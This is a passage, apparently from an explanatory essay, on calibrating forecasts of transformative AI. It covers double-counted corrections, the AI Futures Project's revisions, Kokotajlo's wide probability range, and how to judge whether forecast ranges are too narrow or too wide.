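Optimistic corrections can also be applied twice. Ajeya Cotra's March guess about time horizons already corrected for an earlier underestimate, so anyone who raised it further because forecasters keep underestimating AI would have repeated that correction. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the group's forecasts, moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier, and headed its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A fixed correction in either direction would have gone against one of those revisions.

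A forecaster can avoid double counting by fitting a correction to the same kind of forecast it will be applied to, whether that is raw model output or a published median. It also helps to check what a forecast leaves out. Since August 2026, the *AI 2027* group's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants the likely real-world date still has to add time for regulation or a deliberate slowdown, and doing so isn't double counting.

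### How wide the range should be

The argument for broad timelines starts from the fact that informed people disagree too much for any of them to be confident that the others are wrong. Individual forecasters are also often less certain than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost every intellectual task, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Lengthening the four years to his median by a third would have moved it to 2031, a small change compared with the width of the range.

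A single date also leads to bad plans. Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of such AI during the current presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Long projects can still be worthwhile. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before a five-year project produces results, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value.

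Some dates in a broad range may deserve more attention than others. People who concentrate on early dates argue that an early arrival would leave less time to prepare and be more dangerous, so work aimed at those dates matters more than their probability alone suggests. That is a reason to plan differently, but it shouldn't change the forecast. A planner who moves the median earlier to be safe and also gives early dates extra weight corrects twice for the same risk.

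Ranges can be too wide as well. One that runs from next year to 2200 will almost never be wrong, but it is of little use to a planner. Kaack and colleagues therefore judged forecasts with a score that penalises unnecessary width as well as misses. Forecasters can check their own ranges for both faults by recording them for AI milestones due within a year or two and counting how often the result falls inside. If 80% ranges contain only half of the results, they are too narrow, and if they contain nearly all of them, they are too wide. The resulting adjustment is most reliable for other short-term forecasts of the same kind and becomes more of a guess as the horizon grows.
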